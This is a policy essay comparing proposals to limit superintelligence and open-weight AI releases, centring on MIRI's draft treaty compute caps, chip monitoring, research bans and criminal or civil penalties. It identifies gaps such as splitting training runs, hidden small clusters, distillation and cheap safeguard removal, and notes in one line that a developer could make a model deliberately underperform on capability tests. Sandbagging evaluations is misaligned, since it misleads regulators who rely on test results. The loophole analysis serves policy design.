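The British government's main worry is harm to innovation. On 3 February 2026, Lord Leong promised on the government's behalf to legislate where necessary, but carefully, to keep the country competitive (Hansard, *AI Superintelligence Debate*). A spokesperson had told the Epoch Times in December that existing rules covered AI.

Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, replies that a country can prohibit superintelligence and restrict what leads to it while leaving many harmless specialised uses alone. That answers the objection for a program that reads medical scans, but it is less reassuring for developers of open-weight language models, which are general by design. Such a model may get better at hacking because it has got better at programming. To address this, the bill would require developers to manage abilities likely to carry over into the forbidden skills.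 Programming is surely one of those abilities, and it is also one of the main reasons people want these models.

A national ban also does not bind developers in other countries, as the bill's supporters accept. The legislator writing in PoliticsHome acknowledged that the bill might not produce an international agreement on its own, but argued that it would force the government to confront the threat, and wanted Britain to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to press for talks. A former Defence Secretary argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that Britain's own control over AI depends on prohibiting superintelligence.

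A country can reasonably be the first to ban superintelligence. Britain would lose little by giving up a system that no one could control, whatever other countries do. It is harder to defend being the first to restrict open weights, because British developers would lose the right to publish while attackers in Britain could still download Chinese models of similar strength.

ControlAI's answer is the treaty, which looks like the weakest part of *A Narrow Path*. The plan calls for national regulators with adequate independence from political decision-making. China, whose companies publish most of the leading open-weight models, has no tradition of regulators who can defy the ruling party. A Chinese regulator might enforce the rules strictly while the leadership wanted it to, but it could not be relied on to stop a domestic company from publishing a model's weights if the leadership wanted them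 published.

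## MIRI's draft treaty on AI training and research

Under MIRI's draft agreement, American inspectors would work inside Chinese data centres and Chinese inspectors inside American ones, and nobody could start a sizeable training run without written approval from both. The agreement therefore does not depend on an independent regulator in China. Four members of MIRI's technical governance team published the text in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. The team wants to postpone superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades, according to its announcement, *New Report*.

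The idea of a worldwide cap on training compute predates MIRI's draft treaty. Miotti (2023) proposed one in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, before he ran ControlAI.

MIRI's draft agreement would limit the publication of model weights mainly by stopping anyone from training a stronger model that could be published. No article in it forbids publishing weights.

### Why the draft starts with chips

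MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction. If they are right, keeping a superintelligence's weights on its developer's own servers would be about as dangerous as letting anyone download them, because the danger comes from the model and not from the people using it.

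Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running. If such a model existed, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would take much more intrusive monitoring.

Chips are also easier to track than files. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that most AI chips pass through a few companies. Nvidia designs them, TSMC makes them, and TSMC's most advanced machines come only from the Dutch company ASML.

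This is a good argument for starting with chips if the main danger is a model that nobody can control. It is less useful to someone who mainly fears hackers or terrorists, since they can do harm with existing models.

### The limits on training

The draft sets one cap for training a new model and a lower one for post-training, the further training of a finished model. Any training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training.

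| Compute used in the run | Training a new model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| up to 10²² FLOP | no oversight | no oversight |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | approval and monitoring | approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | approval and monitoring | prohibited |
| above 10²⁴ FLOP | prohibited | prohibited |

For a monitored training run, the developer would give a new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The CTB could ask for copies of the model during and after training, and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions to the caps, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars.

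An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would oversee the CTB. The head of the CTB could change the caps immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

The main cap is a tenth of the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed the cap by mid-2025. When MIRI posted its reasons on the forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out that no regulator had dared to set a limit nearly that low, and that MIRI would have to show that the danger was close enough to justify it.

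MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues for a cautious limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. Scher and colleagues add that training methods will probably improve before any agreement takes effect, so a model trained at the cap will be stronger than one trained with the same compute today. They also cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits forced navies to scrap existing ships.

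Another reader argued that the limits could be looser because no existing model had caused a catastrophe. If the largest models took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and better methods cut that to a tenth, a group with 64 H100 chips would still need roughly 50 years to train one, so the reader thought clusters of that size could go unmonitored. MIRI replied that the disagreement came mostly from its much lower cap on training compute.

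Caution makes sense if one mistake could kill everyone. But this argument supports a low cap without specifically supporting 10²⁴, and Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses that need more study.

### What people could do with model weights

Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are already public. They think governments can still prevent large modifications, which is the purpose of the lower cap on further training.

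That cap allows a lot of smaller modification. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, so 10²² FLOP would be enough to train it further on 10²² ÷ (6 × 104 billion), or about 16 billion tokens. That is more text than in 100,000 books, and far more than anyone needs to remove a model's safeguards. Under the draft, someone who downloaded the model could do this without telling anyone.

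The caps also apply to each run separately, and the draft sets no limit on the total across successive runs. A group could therefore train a downloaded model for a week, stop just below 10²² FLOP, and start again. A cap on all the training a model has received since the agreement began could fix this.

The rules on chips might affect downloaders more than the caps do. Any group of connected chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1,400 gigabytes even after heavy compression. People could still download the model, but they would have to use a monitored facility to run it entirely on AI chips. They could instead keep part of it in ordinary computer memory, but it would run more slowly.

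A developer could apparently publish a new model that stayed within the caps. Below 10²² FLOP, the developer would need no permission. In the monitored band, inspectors could refuse approval or demand changes, and the draft does not list the grounds for doing so. A strict inspector might therefore make the developer keep the weights private, although no article of the draft requires it.

The draft also has no specific rule about weights that a prohibited training run has already produced. A state that discovers such a run must halt and report it, but if someone posted the weights online, the participating states would face the irreversible release that other groups' plans try to prevent.

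### Finding the chips

Owners could keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and be monitored, but smaller clusters would have to move. Inspectors could use cameras, measure electricity use and rerun some of the owner's declared work to check that it was genuine. They could also slow the connections between chips. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a model does, so chips with slow connections can run models for users but are hard to use for training.

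Governments would look for the largest clusters first. The table compares Scher and colleagues' schedule with the time each cluster would need to reach the caps. They assume that each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful low-precision operations a second.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registering such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | day 1 |
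| 1,000 | 1.2 days | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 12 days | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 73 days | 2 years | year 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 years | 32 years | never |

The schedule is just fast enough for new models, because authorities would reach most clusters shortly before a prohibited training run could finish. But it is too slow for downloaded models, because a hidden cluster of 100 chips could pass the limit on further training in 12 days, almost three months before authorities expected to find it. The schedule also conflicts with Article V, which gives states 120 days to consolidate every covered cluster, even though small ones might take two years to find.

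Scher and colleagues admit that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to locate, and estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version, Scher (2025) acknowledged that it is difficult to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. The team proposes combining sales records, satellite images, spies, inspections and whistleblowers, who could get asylum abroad. This should work well against a large secret data centre, which needs a lot of electricity and staff, but a few researchers with a new method and ordinary computers would be much harder to catch.

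### Limits on research

A cap on compute becomes less effective if training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² a little over four years from now, and 16 unmonitored H100s could train it in a week. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit on unmonitored chips until they were monitoring home computers, which the team considers wrong and perhaps impossible.

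Progress could also be faster. A December 2025 MIRI analysis suggested that the compute needed to catch up with existing models might fall by a factor of 60 each year. At that rate, the same hundredfold gain would take less than 14 months.

Article VIII therefore restricts research into:

- training methods that would significantly advance general AI towards superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the compute it needs
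- ways to train a model on scattered computers, outside monitored facilities
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- faster or more efficient AI chips.

The CTB would decide which of this research to monitor and which to prohibit. States would have to bar anyone from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Developers who released code along with a permitted model's weights would therefore run a greater risk of breaking the rules than those who released only the weights, because the code could reveal a prohibited training method.

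The obvious objection is that these restrictions would limit scientific freedom. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to keep the caps effective. They would leave research on specific uses, such as drug discovery, unrestricted. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff in total, so only a small number of people would need close monitoring. Officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

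The team has narrowed the ban. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Its *Article VIII* covered any improvement to frontier training methods that made models more capable or efficient. The November text covers only improvements with a "significant" or "dramatic" effect, but the commentary still calls for a ban on all research that might make AI more efficient to train. A researcher who found a way to train models 10% more efficiently could not tell from the text and commentary whether she was allowed to publish it.

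Critics also worry that a government could abuse these powers. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could control a superintelligence, which would be a greater threat to freedom. This is less reassuring to someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming but can easily imagine a government monitoring its scientists.

### From treaty duties to national crimes

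The agreement would bind states, and each state would have to pass laws that bind its own people. An American engineer who trained a model above the cap would break an American statute, and the United States would break the agreement if it permitted the run. Scher and colleagues compare this with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States implemented through an act of Congress in 1998.

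Article IV requires states to ban training above the caps but sets no punishment. Article IX requires states to punish prohibited research with penalties that are proportionate and strong enough to deter it. Each country would decide on prison terms, whether to punish honest mistakes, and whether to prosecute the company or its employees. The commentary suggests that penalties may need to be severe and cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which people could go to prison for disclosing nuclear secrets.

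The Atomic Energy Act is an uncertain precedent for controlling publication. It treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violated the First Amendment.

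Article II of the draft treaty presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. A country that let a company train an ordinary chatbot above the cap could therefore face the same presumption as one secretly building superintelligence. Article XII lets states respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities, including those in countries that never joined the treaty. The Executive Council would review whether an attack was necessary and proportionate only after it had begun.

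### China's part and the 2026 revisions

Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign the treaty. They expect this to change if leaders come to understand the danger. They also argue that an American pause alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. In a memo updated on 13 October 2026, MIRI collects statements to show that China has been willing to engage on AI governance since at least 2017. This willingness is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that China would let American inspectors into its data centres.

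The voting rules are another problem, because a surprise inspection would need the consent of every member of the Executive Council. China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Each country would still have its own spies and satellites, but these cannot always replace a visit.

The team does not expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once. They could begin with hotlines and advance notice of large training runs. The team also suggests that the United States work with China now on standards for open-weight models that might help people make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. Such standards could affect publication long before any cap on training took effect.

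MIRI left the caps unchanged in its May 2026 summary. In July, Scher and colleagues published the proposal in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference, a meeting on safe and ethical AI. The governance team has also studied possible weaknesses in the plan. In April it examined whether secret training on scattered computers could undermine international limits. In August it published a study of inference scaling, which is getting better answers from a model by using more computing power on each question. Training caps do not limit inference scaling, so people who already have a model's weights could get more out of it without further training.

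## Which real models each plan would have stopped

MIRI's cap would have stopped two open-weight models that people have already downloaded all over the world. Some of the other plans would have let one or both of them through. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-V3 that December. The usual estimate of training compute takes one line for each:

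- DeepSeek-V3: 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The table assumes that each rule was in force before training began and bound both developers, although an American statute would not have bound DeepSeek. A question mark means that a test, an official's judgement or unclear wording could change the answer.

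| Rule | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone's example tiers | permit needed to train; publication presumably forbidden (?) | forbidden | the regulator would set the real limits |
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 | permit needed (?) | permit needed (?) | a model with low test scores that is not near the frontier needs only registration and monthly tests |
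| Center for AI Policy, 2025 | free (?) | free (?) | the $1 billion limit may cover one model or all of a company's training |
| ControlAI's licences | free (?) | permit needed (?) | a banned capability would forbid either model; the shutdown duty might rule out publishing Llama |
| MIRI's draft treaty | forbidden | forbidden | the treaty body could grant an exception |
| A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, for comparison | free | free | |

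Under the Center's 2024 bill, both models would start in the medium-concern tier and need permits only if they reached 80% on a listed benchmark or came very near the frontier. DeepSeek-V3 probably came near enough. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and OpenAI announced models of comparable ability at software in early 2025. DeepSeek built its model, R1, by training V3 further.

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP therefore covers models that anyone can already download. A limit of 10²⁶ would have missed both the Llama and DeepSeek models, and is more than two and a half times the compute used to train Llama. The FRONTIER Act, a 2026 bill in Congress, would require transparency and incident reports from any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on LessWrong. It would not have required Meta or DeepSeek to file reports for these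 two models.

ControlAI's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute would require a licence for Llama but not for DeepSeek-V3. This doesn't separate the dangerous model from the harmless one, because DeepSeek-V3 was the starting point for a model that rivalled OpenAI's.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which led the open-weight rankings in late 2026, is harder to place without a figure for its training tokens. If it trained on as many tokens as Llama, its 104 billion active parameters would put its training compute at 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under ControlAI's threshold. It would cross that threshold at about 16 trillion tokens. Gladstone's example would block publication either way, and MIRI's cap would forbid the training. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would probably not cover this model either, since reaching it would take ten times Llama's tokens or a huge amount of later training.

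Many popular models are far smaller. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times the size of others. Training a one-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²² FLOP. Only MIRI's draft would require approval for such a model, unless it had an ability that ControlAI wanted to ban.

### Exemptions and models already released

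The Center for AI Policy's bills and MIRI's draft make allowances for narrow AI, but these would not help the publisher of a general-purpose language model. The spending limit in the Center's 2025 bill might help. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip, training DeepSeek-V3 would cost about $4.6 million, less than a tenth of the cost of training Llama. Both models would be exempt if the $1 billion limit applies to each model separately. If it applies to a company's total spending, Meta might need a permit for Llama while DeepSeek could publish a rival model without one.

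The plans also differ on models that already exist when the law takes effect. Mowshowitz noted that the Center's 2024 bill had a grandfather clause, which left existing systems under the old rules. But the bill also made it a misdemeanour to improve a frontier model without a permit. If someone fine-tuned an exempt copy of Llama, the agency would probably have had to decide whether the exemption covered the new version.

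MIRI's draft would clearly let people keep using Llama and DeepSeek-V3, which were both public before it appeared, but nobody could train either further with more than 10²³ FLOP in one run. ControlAI's licence covers training, so finished models would seem to be unaffected unless they have a banned capability. Gladstone's example is the hardest to apply to existing models, because it put GPT-4, which was already on sale, in the tier of models that nobody was supposed to develop.

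A generous grandfather clause makes a law easier to pass and adds little risk if the existing models are harmless. But it also gives developers a reason to publish before the law takes effect. Exempting only models published before the bill is introduced would reduce that incentive, though developers would then face months of uncertainty about a law that might never pass.

### How a compute limit ages

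Suppose the estimate that MIRI's team uses is right, and the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. The time until a model as good as an existing one fits under a limit is then:

years ≈ log(original compute ÷ limit) ÷ log 3

A model as good as DeepSeek-V3 would fit under a limit of 10²⁴ after about 1.1 years, in early 2026. One as good as Llama 3.1 would fit under 10²⁵ after 1.2 years and under 10²⁴ after 3.3 years, towards the end of 2027. If the compute needed instead fell by a factor of 60 a year, as a later MIRI analysis suggested it might, a developer could match Llama 3.1 under the 10²⁴ limit in eleven months. These dates depend on the assumed rates, but even at the slower rate a fixed limit becomes largely ineffective within a few years.

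An agency could keep lowering the limit. Harris and colleagues wanted regulators to update their limit according to how much warning emergency planners needed. The Center's 2024 bill required its agency to review the thresholds for high-concern systems by 1 September each year and fix any that were inadequate. Mowshowitz wanted officials to use the review to drop unnecessary thresholds as well.

Lowering the limit every year could extend a rule written for a few large companies to university students. If officials cut a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to a third of its level each year, after five years it would stand at 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which costs less than $6,000 at the same rental price. If nobody lowers the limit, one set in dollars becomes too loose even faster than one set in FLOP, because a dollar also buys more operations as chips improve.

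Developers can also borrow ability from a stronger model through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the stronger one's answers. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), an article in the legal publication JOLT Digest, describes this as a way to obtain powerful capabilities with a fraction of the compute. Training an eight-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of such answers would take about 5 × 10²² FLOP. The far larger amount used to train the stronger model would not count unless the law required it. In Gladstone's example, the smaller model would not even have to be tested on the MMLU exam, since that requirement began at 10²³ FLOP.

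New York's legislators tried to close this gap with the RAISE Act. The version described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) covered smaller models derived from large ones, but only applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on compute. It would cover a big company distilling its own model but miss a small group distilling a published one, which matters more for open weights.

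The third difficulty is how to count compute used after the original training, as with R1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Center's 2024 bill counted only the "final training run", while California's frontier AI law, the TFAIA, adds fine-tuning and other modifications to the original total, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The cumulative total is a better measure of the compute that went into a model, but it causes a problem if the law places duties on whoever did the last step, because anyone who spent $100 adapting Llama would have a model with a total above 10²⁵ FLOP.

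The FRONTIER Act's transparency duty applies to a "new or substantially modified" frontier model, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Representative Trahan's office. That spares trivial changes, but someone has to decide which changes are substantial. Removing a model's safeguards takes very little compute and may matter more than a month of further training.

People can also use more compute when they run a model. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of producing a working cyberattack, each attempt is independent, and the attacker can tell when one works. With five attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With 50 attempts, it is more than 99%. The weights and training compute are the same in both cases.

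### Judging a model by what it can do

A law could cover models based on their dangerous abilities, regardless of compute. Senator Warner's office (2026) published a bill in July that defines covered models this way. It covers a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety.

GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Firefox, so it would probably qualify no matter how little compute Z.ai had used. Llama 3.1 is harder to classify because the definition doesn't say what score counts as high performance. The words "could be modified" are important for open weights because they cover the model with its safeguards removed.

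The best reason to use compute instead of capability tests is that the tests need a finished model, so they come too late to stop its training. This reason is much weaker for a law on publication, because officials can test the finished model while its weights are still private and block its release.

The tests can fail in several ways. A developer can deliberately make a model do badly on them. Testers may also stop too early. In the example above, five attempts would probably all fail, but a patient attacker would almost certainly succeed eventually. Results also may not hold for later versions of a model. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which small, apparently harmless changes weakened a model's safety training, and standard evaluations often failed to detect this.

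A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A law that relied on written questions about laboratory work could ban a model that gave beginners little help in the lab. Trials like the one by Hong and colleagues would be more informative, but they are slow and may still be inconclusive.

Any score limit also gives developers an incentive to land just below it. The released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81% on Moonshot's own hacking test. If a law set the limit at 80% on that test, slightly heavier filtering of the training data would make the model legal to publish but leave most of its hacking ability intact.

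Lawmakers can use both kinds of threshold. In *Vision into Action*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, proposed that regulators set several thresholds, including one for training compute, and give extra scrutiny to any model that crosses at least one. This would catch a distilled model with a dangerous ability even if its training used little compute. It would also catch large harmless models, which is tolerable only if scrutiny means a test rather than a prohibition.

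Requiring a developer to meet several conditions at once narrows a plan's coverage. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes the FRONTIER Act's "large developer" as one with both $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A well-funded laboratory that gave all its models away might never reach the revenue figure. However capable its models were, it would then be exempt from the published safety framework and annual independent audit that the bill requires of large developers.

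In a law on publication, compute works best as a simple first filter, followed by tests of the finished model to decide whether its developer may release the weights. The Center's 2024 bill came closest to this. Its threshold of 10²⁴ would have covered both DeepSeek-V3 and Llama without banning either, but an official would still have had to choose the tests and decide how much danger to allow.

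## Prison, fines or liability: the penalties proposed

A developer who broke the rules could face anything from a lawsuit to life in prison, depending on the plan. The Center for AI Policy and ControlAI wrote prison terms into their bills. Gladstone AI proposed felony charges, but the summary by Harris and colleagues gives no sentence lengths. MIRI's draft treaty would leave punishment to each country, and PauseAI's proposed treaty presumably would too.

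The Future of Life Institute (2026) drafted a bill for American states that relies on lawsuits. It would class developing, training and releasing a frontier model as abnormally dangerous, as courts have long classed activities such as blasting. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, under which people could go to prison for sharing a model. He wanted to cut China off from American AI, not to prevent a catastrophe.

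| Plan or bill | Who, and for what | State of mind | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone AI, 2024 | developers who defy an order to stop or breach licence conditions | not given in the summary | felony, no term given |
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 (felony) | anyone who goes ahead after a refusal or breaks a permit condition | generally knowledge | 10 to 25 years in prison |
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 (misdemeanour) | anyone who goes ahead without applying | not specified here | 6 months to a year in jail, plus fines |
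| Center for AI Policy, 2024 (civil) | anyone responsible for harm | none, except that honest error can be a defence | full damages, possibly punitive damages too |
| Center for AI Policy, 2025 | developers, makers of add-ons and users responsible for a catastrophe | not given in the summary | damages; private groups need $1 billion in losses to sue |
| ControlAI, 2026 | anyone who develops, deploys or operates superintelligence | intent, or recklessness for development | up to life in prison, and forfeiture of the weights |
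| MIRI, 2025 | people who do prohibited training or research | each country decides | each country decides |
| Hawley, 2025 (import and export) | anyone who brings AI technology from China or sends it there | wilfulness for the crime, none for the civil penalty | crime: $1 million and 20 years; civil: $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction |
| Hawley, 2025 (research) | Americans who do AI research in China or with Chinese institutions | intent | $100 million for an organisation, $1 million for a person |
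| Future of Life Institute, 2026 | frontier developers, for catastrophic harm | none | damages |

The prison terms given for the Center's bill come from Mowshowitz's reading of it. The penalty figures for imports and exports under Hawley's bill come from the export-control law it refers to.

The legal site Just Security explains that a crime normally requires both a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. A developer who sincerely believed that its model was below the legal limit might therefore avoid prison but still owe damages under strict liability. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, the developer could not defend itself by showing that the model had acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

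Criminal law also covers people who help others commit a crime, so prosecutors could charge an engineer who knowingly prepared an illegal release. Harris and colleagues wanted lawmakers to work out who is to blame "across all levels of the AI supply chain", which could include the company that rented out the chips.

### Hawley's decoupling bill

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and Hawley introduced his bill nine days later. His office linked the two in its announcement, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, noting that DeepSeek had "sent American technology stocks plummeting".

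The bill has three main prohibitions. Starting 180 days after it became law, nobody could export AI technology or intellectual property to China, or import any developed there. Americans could not do AI research in China or with Chinese universities, companies or government bodies. After a year, they could not knowingly invest in or lend to Chinese AI companies that assist surveillance, serve China's military strategy or are implicated in human rights abuses.

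For imports and exports, Hawley borrowed the penalties of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The maximum is a $1 million fine and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. Reports that he wanted to jail people for downloading DeepSeek are based on these penalties. An unsigned article, *Hawley's AI Bill Proposes Jail for Downloading Chinese AI Models*, says they would apply to people who "knowingly download" such models.

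The reading is plausible, although the words "download" and "DeepSeek" do not appear in the bill. The ban covers software and copyrighted works, which people usually move across borders as files, and the bill does not limit importing to physical goods. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the downloader acted wilfully, which in American criminal law usually means that she knew she was breaking the law. The article's word, "knowingly", usually means only that she knew what she was doing. If she had downloaded the model from a server in Virginia, she could also argue that she had imported nothing because the file was already in the country.

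The government could impose the civil penalty without proving that the violation was wilful. Export law caps it at the greater of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, before adjustment for inflation. A student could therefore owe up to $300,000 for downloading a free file. But the bill does not forbid possessing or using a Chinese model, so people who downloaded one before the deadline could apparently keep it.

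The export ban could do more to stop publication. *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025) interprets it to mean that a researcher who posts AI code publicly has exported it if a Chinese institution downloads it. The same reasoning applies to weights. An American company that published a model would expect Chinese users to download it, so it would struggle to claim the export was accidental. The bill has no compute threshold, so even a tiny model would be covered.

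On this reading, Hawley's bill would restrict American open-weight releases more broadly than any of the safety groups' plans. The Commerce Department might have softened the restrictions, since the bill refers to licences and gives the department 90 days to write regulations.

The bill's research ban carries large fines but no prison term, so a court could imprison someone for importing a model but not for helping a Chinese laboratory build one, unless the help also involved exporting technology. An organisation that broke the ban would also lose its federal contracts and grants, and the government could sue it for three times any losses plus a further fine of up to $100 million. Permanent residents would risk more than citizens, because the bill makes the research offence an "aggravated felony", for which the government can deport non-citizens.

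Gupta and Reddie object mainly that the bill's definition of AI covers nearly all software. It includes any automated system that uses computation to "collect data or observations", so a weather app would qualify. Chinese engineers have also contributed to basic tools such as PyTorch, the most popular software library for building neural networks, and American companies often cannot say where all their code came from. An AI company might therefore be unable to comply even if it never used a Chinese model.

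The research ban would also affect a lot of ordinary science. Gupta and Reddie report that 19% of American AI publications have a Chinese co-author, and they ask whether a university could be liable for training a Chinese student who later went home. They go too far in suggesting that past joint work would become a problem retroactively, because the Constitution forbids punishing someone for an act that was legal at the time. They also question how the ban would be enforced, because the Justice and Commerce department teams that would monitor compliance were already very small.

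Senator Hawley's bill was expected to fail without heavy changes. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee on the day he introduced it, and PolicySoup, a site that tracks legislation, lists no later action. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### What fines and damages can deter

Suppose a company spends $100 million on computing power to train a model, then publishes the weights illegally. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have capped the fine for a first violation at 10% of that cost, or $10 million. A later bill by Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal would set a minimum fine of $1 million a day, which would come to $30 million after 30 days.

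A company that cares only about money will obey if:

chance of having to pay × fine > gain from publishing

The authorities would almost certainly learn of a release by a named company, because the company wants people to use the model. If it expects to gain $50 million in new business, it can pay either fine and still profit. A fine would have to exceed $50 million to deter it.

An anonymous leaker is hard to catch. If the authorities identified one leaker in twenty, and leaking were worth $10,000 to a disgruntled employee, the fine would have to exceed $200,000 to deter him, and he may not have that much. The threat of prison may affect him more, but criminologists generally find that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence.

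Developers are more likely to catch a leaker if they mark each copy they share. When a watermarked Mistral model leaked in 2024, the company attributed the leak to an employee of one of its early customers. Marking helps less if a thief takes the original file or removes the mark.

A daily fine gives a company a reason to end a violation quickly. That makes sense if the company has failed to file a safety report or refused to let inspectors in, but nobody can end the publication of a model that people have already copied. If a fine of $1 million a day stops when the company takes down its own copy, the company might do so after one day and owe just 1% of the model's $100 million training cost. If the fine continues while copies circulate, it passes $100 million after 100 days and keeps growing, although the company can do nothing more to stop the circulation. A single large fine for the release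 avoids both problems, and a smaller daily fine could still apply for as long as the company keeps hosting the file.

Under civil liability, the penalty grows with the harm, so officials don't have to set the right fine in advance. But a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $2 billion can spend $30 million on precautions that reduce the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one percentage point. The precautions would prevent $100 million in expected harm, so they are worthwhile for society. But the company can lose only its $2 billion, so the precautions would save it just $20 million in expected losses, and it would do better financially to skip them.

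Strict liability does not solve this, because it does not give the company more money to pay victims. Compulsory insurance might solve it, if any insurer would sell the policy, because an insurer responsible for the full $10 billion would have reason to insist on the precautions.

Victims of an attack that used open weights would also have to show which model the attacker used. If he ran it on his own computer and nobody seized the machine, they might never find out. A penalty for releasing the weights does not depend on tracing the attack.

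### The argument over prison

The best argument for criminal penalties is that individuals decide whether to publish a model, while the company and its shareholders pay any fine. An executive cannot pass the risk of prison on to the company. Even if the company would treat a $30 million fine as a business cost, it may find nobody willing to approve the release. Prison can also deter people when the possible harm is far greater than the company could pay for.

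American law sometimes holds executives responsible for offenses they did not personally commit. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, after inspectors found rats in one of its food warehouses. He had the authority to prevent the problem and had failed to do so. But he was fined $250, and a long prison term would be much harder to justify on that basis.

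Critics can object that a person needs to know what is illegal before risking prison for it. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP is fairly clear, but a limit based on what a model can do often is not. Under ControlAI's bill, for example, a model's legal status could depend on whether it can evade the police. Mowshowitz had a similar worry about Gladstone's proposal to make breaching licence "conditions" a felony.

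Vague offences also discourage lawful research. A researcher who could go to prison for misjudging a model will avoid work that comes close to breaking the law. She might give up experiments on removing safeguards, even though regulators need those experiments to judge whether a model is safe to publish.

Intent can also be hard to prove. A company that tested its model may have hundreds of pages of results suggesting that its executives thought the model was safe, while one that barely tested has less evidence for its defence but also leaves prosecutors less evidence that anyone knew of the danger. American courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but prosecutors must show that the executives suspected the truth and avoided finding out. ControlAI's recklessness standard makes conviction easier, but it also puts people who made a bad judgement in good faith at risk of conviction.

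Broad offences can also catch people with little power. The Center proposed making it a misdemeanour to use a frontier model without a permit, which could have applied to a hobbyist who downloaded one. Hawley's research ban would expose individual employees to fines of $1 million. In an illegal release, the engineer who uploaded the file may be the easiest person to identify, even if she was following orders.

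Prison is easiest to justify for an executive who publishes a model after an agency has refused permission or ordered her not to. The refusal or order identifies the model, so she knows what is illegal, and prosecutors can prove that she received it. Like the Center's felony, this offence would not cover a developer who never applied for permission. Lawmakers could cover such developers by making it a felony for a company to knowingly release a model above a clear compute threshold without applying. The threshold would have to be high enough to exclude hobbyists.

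### Existing offences for dangerous goods and information

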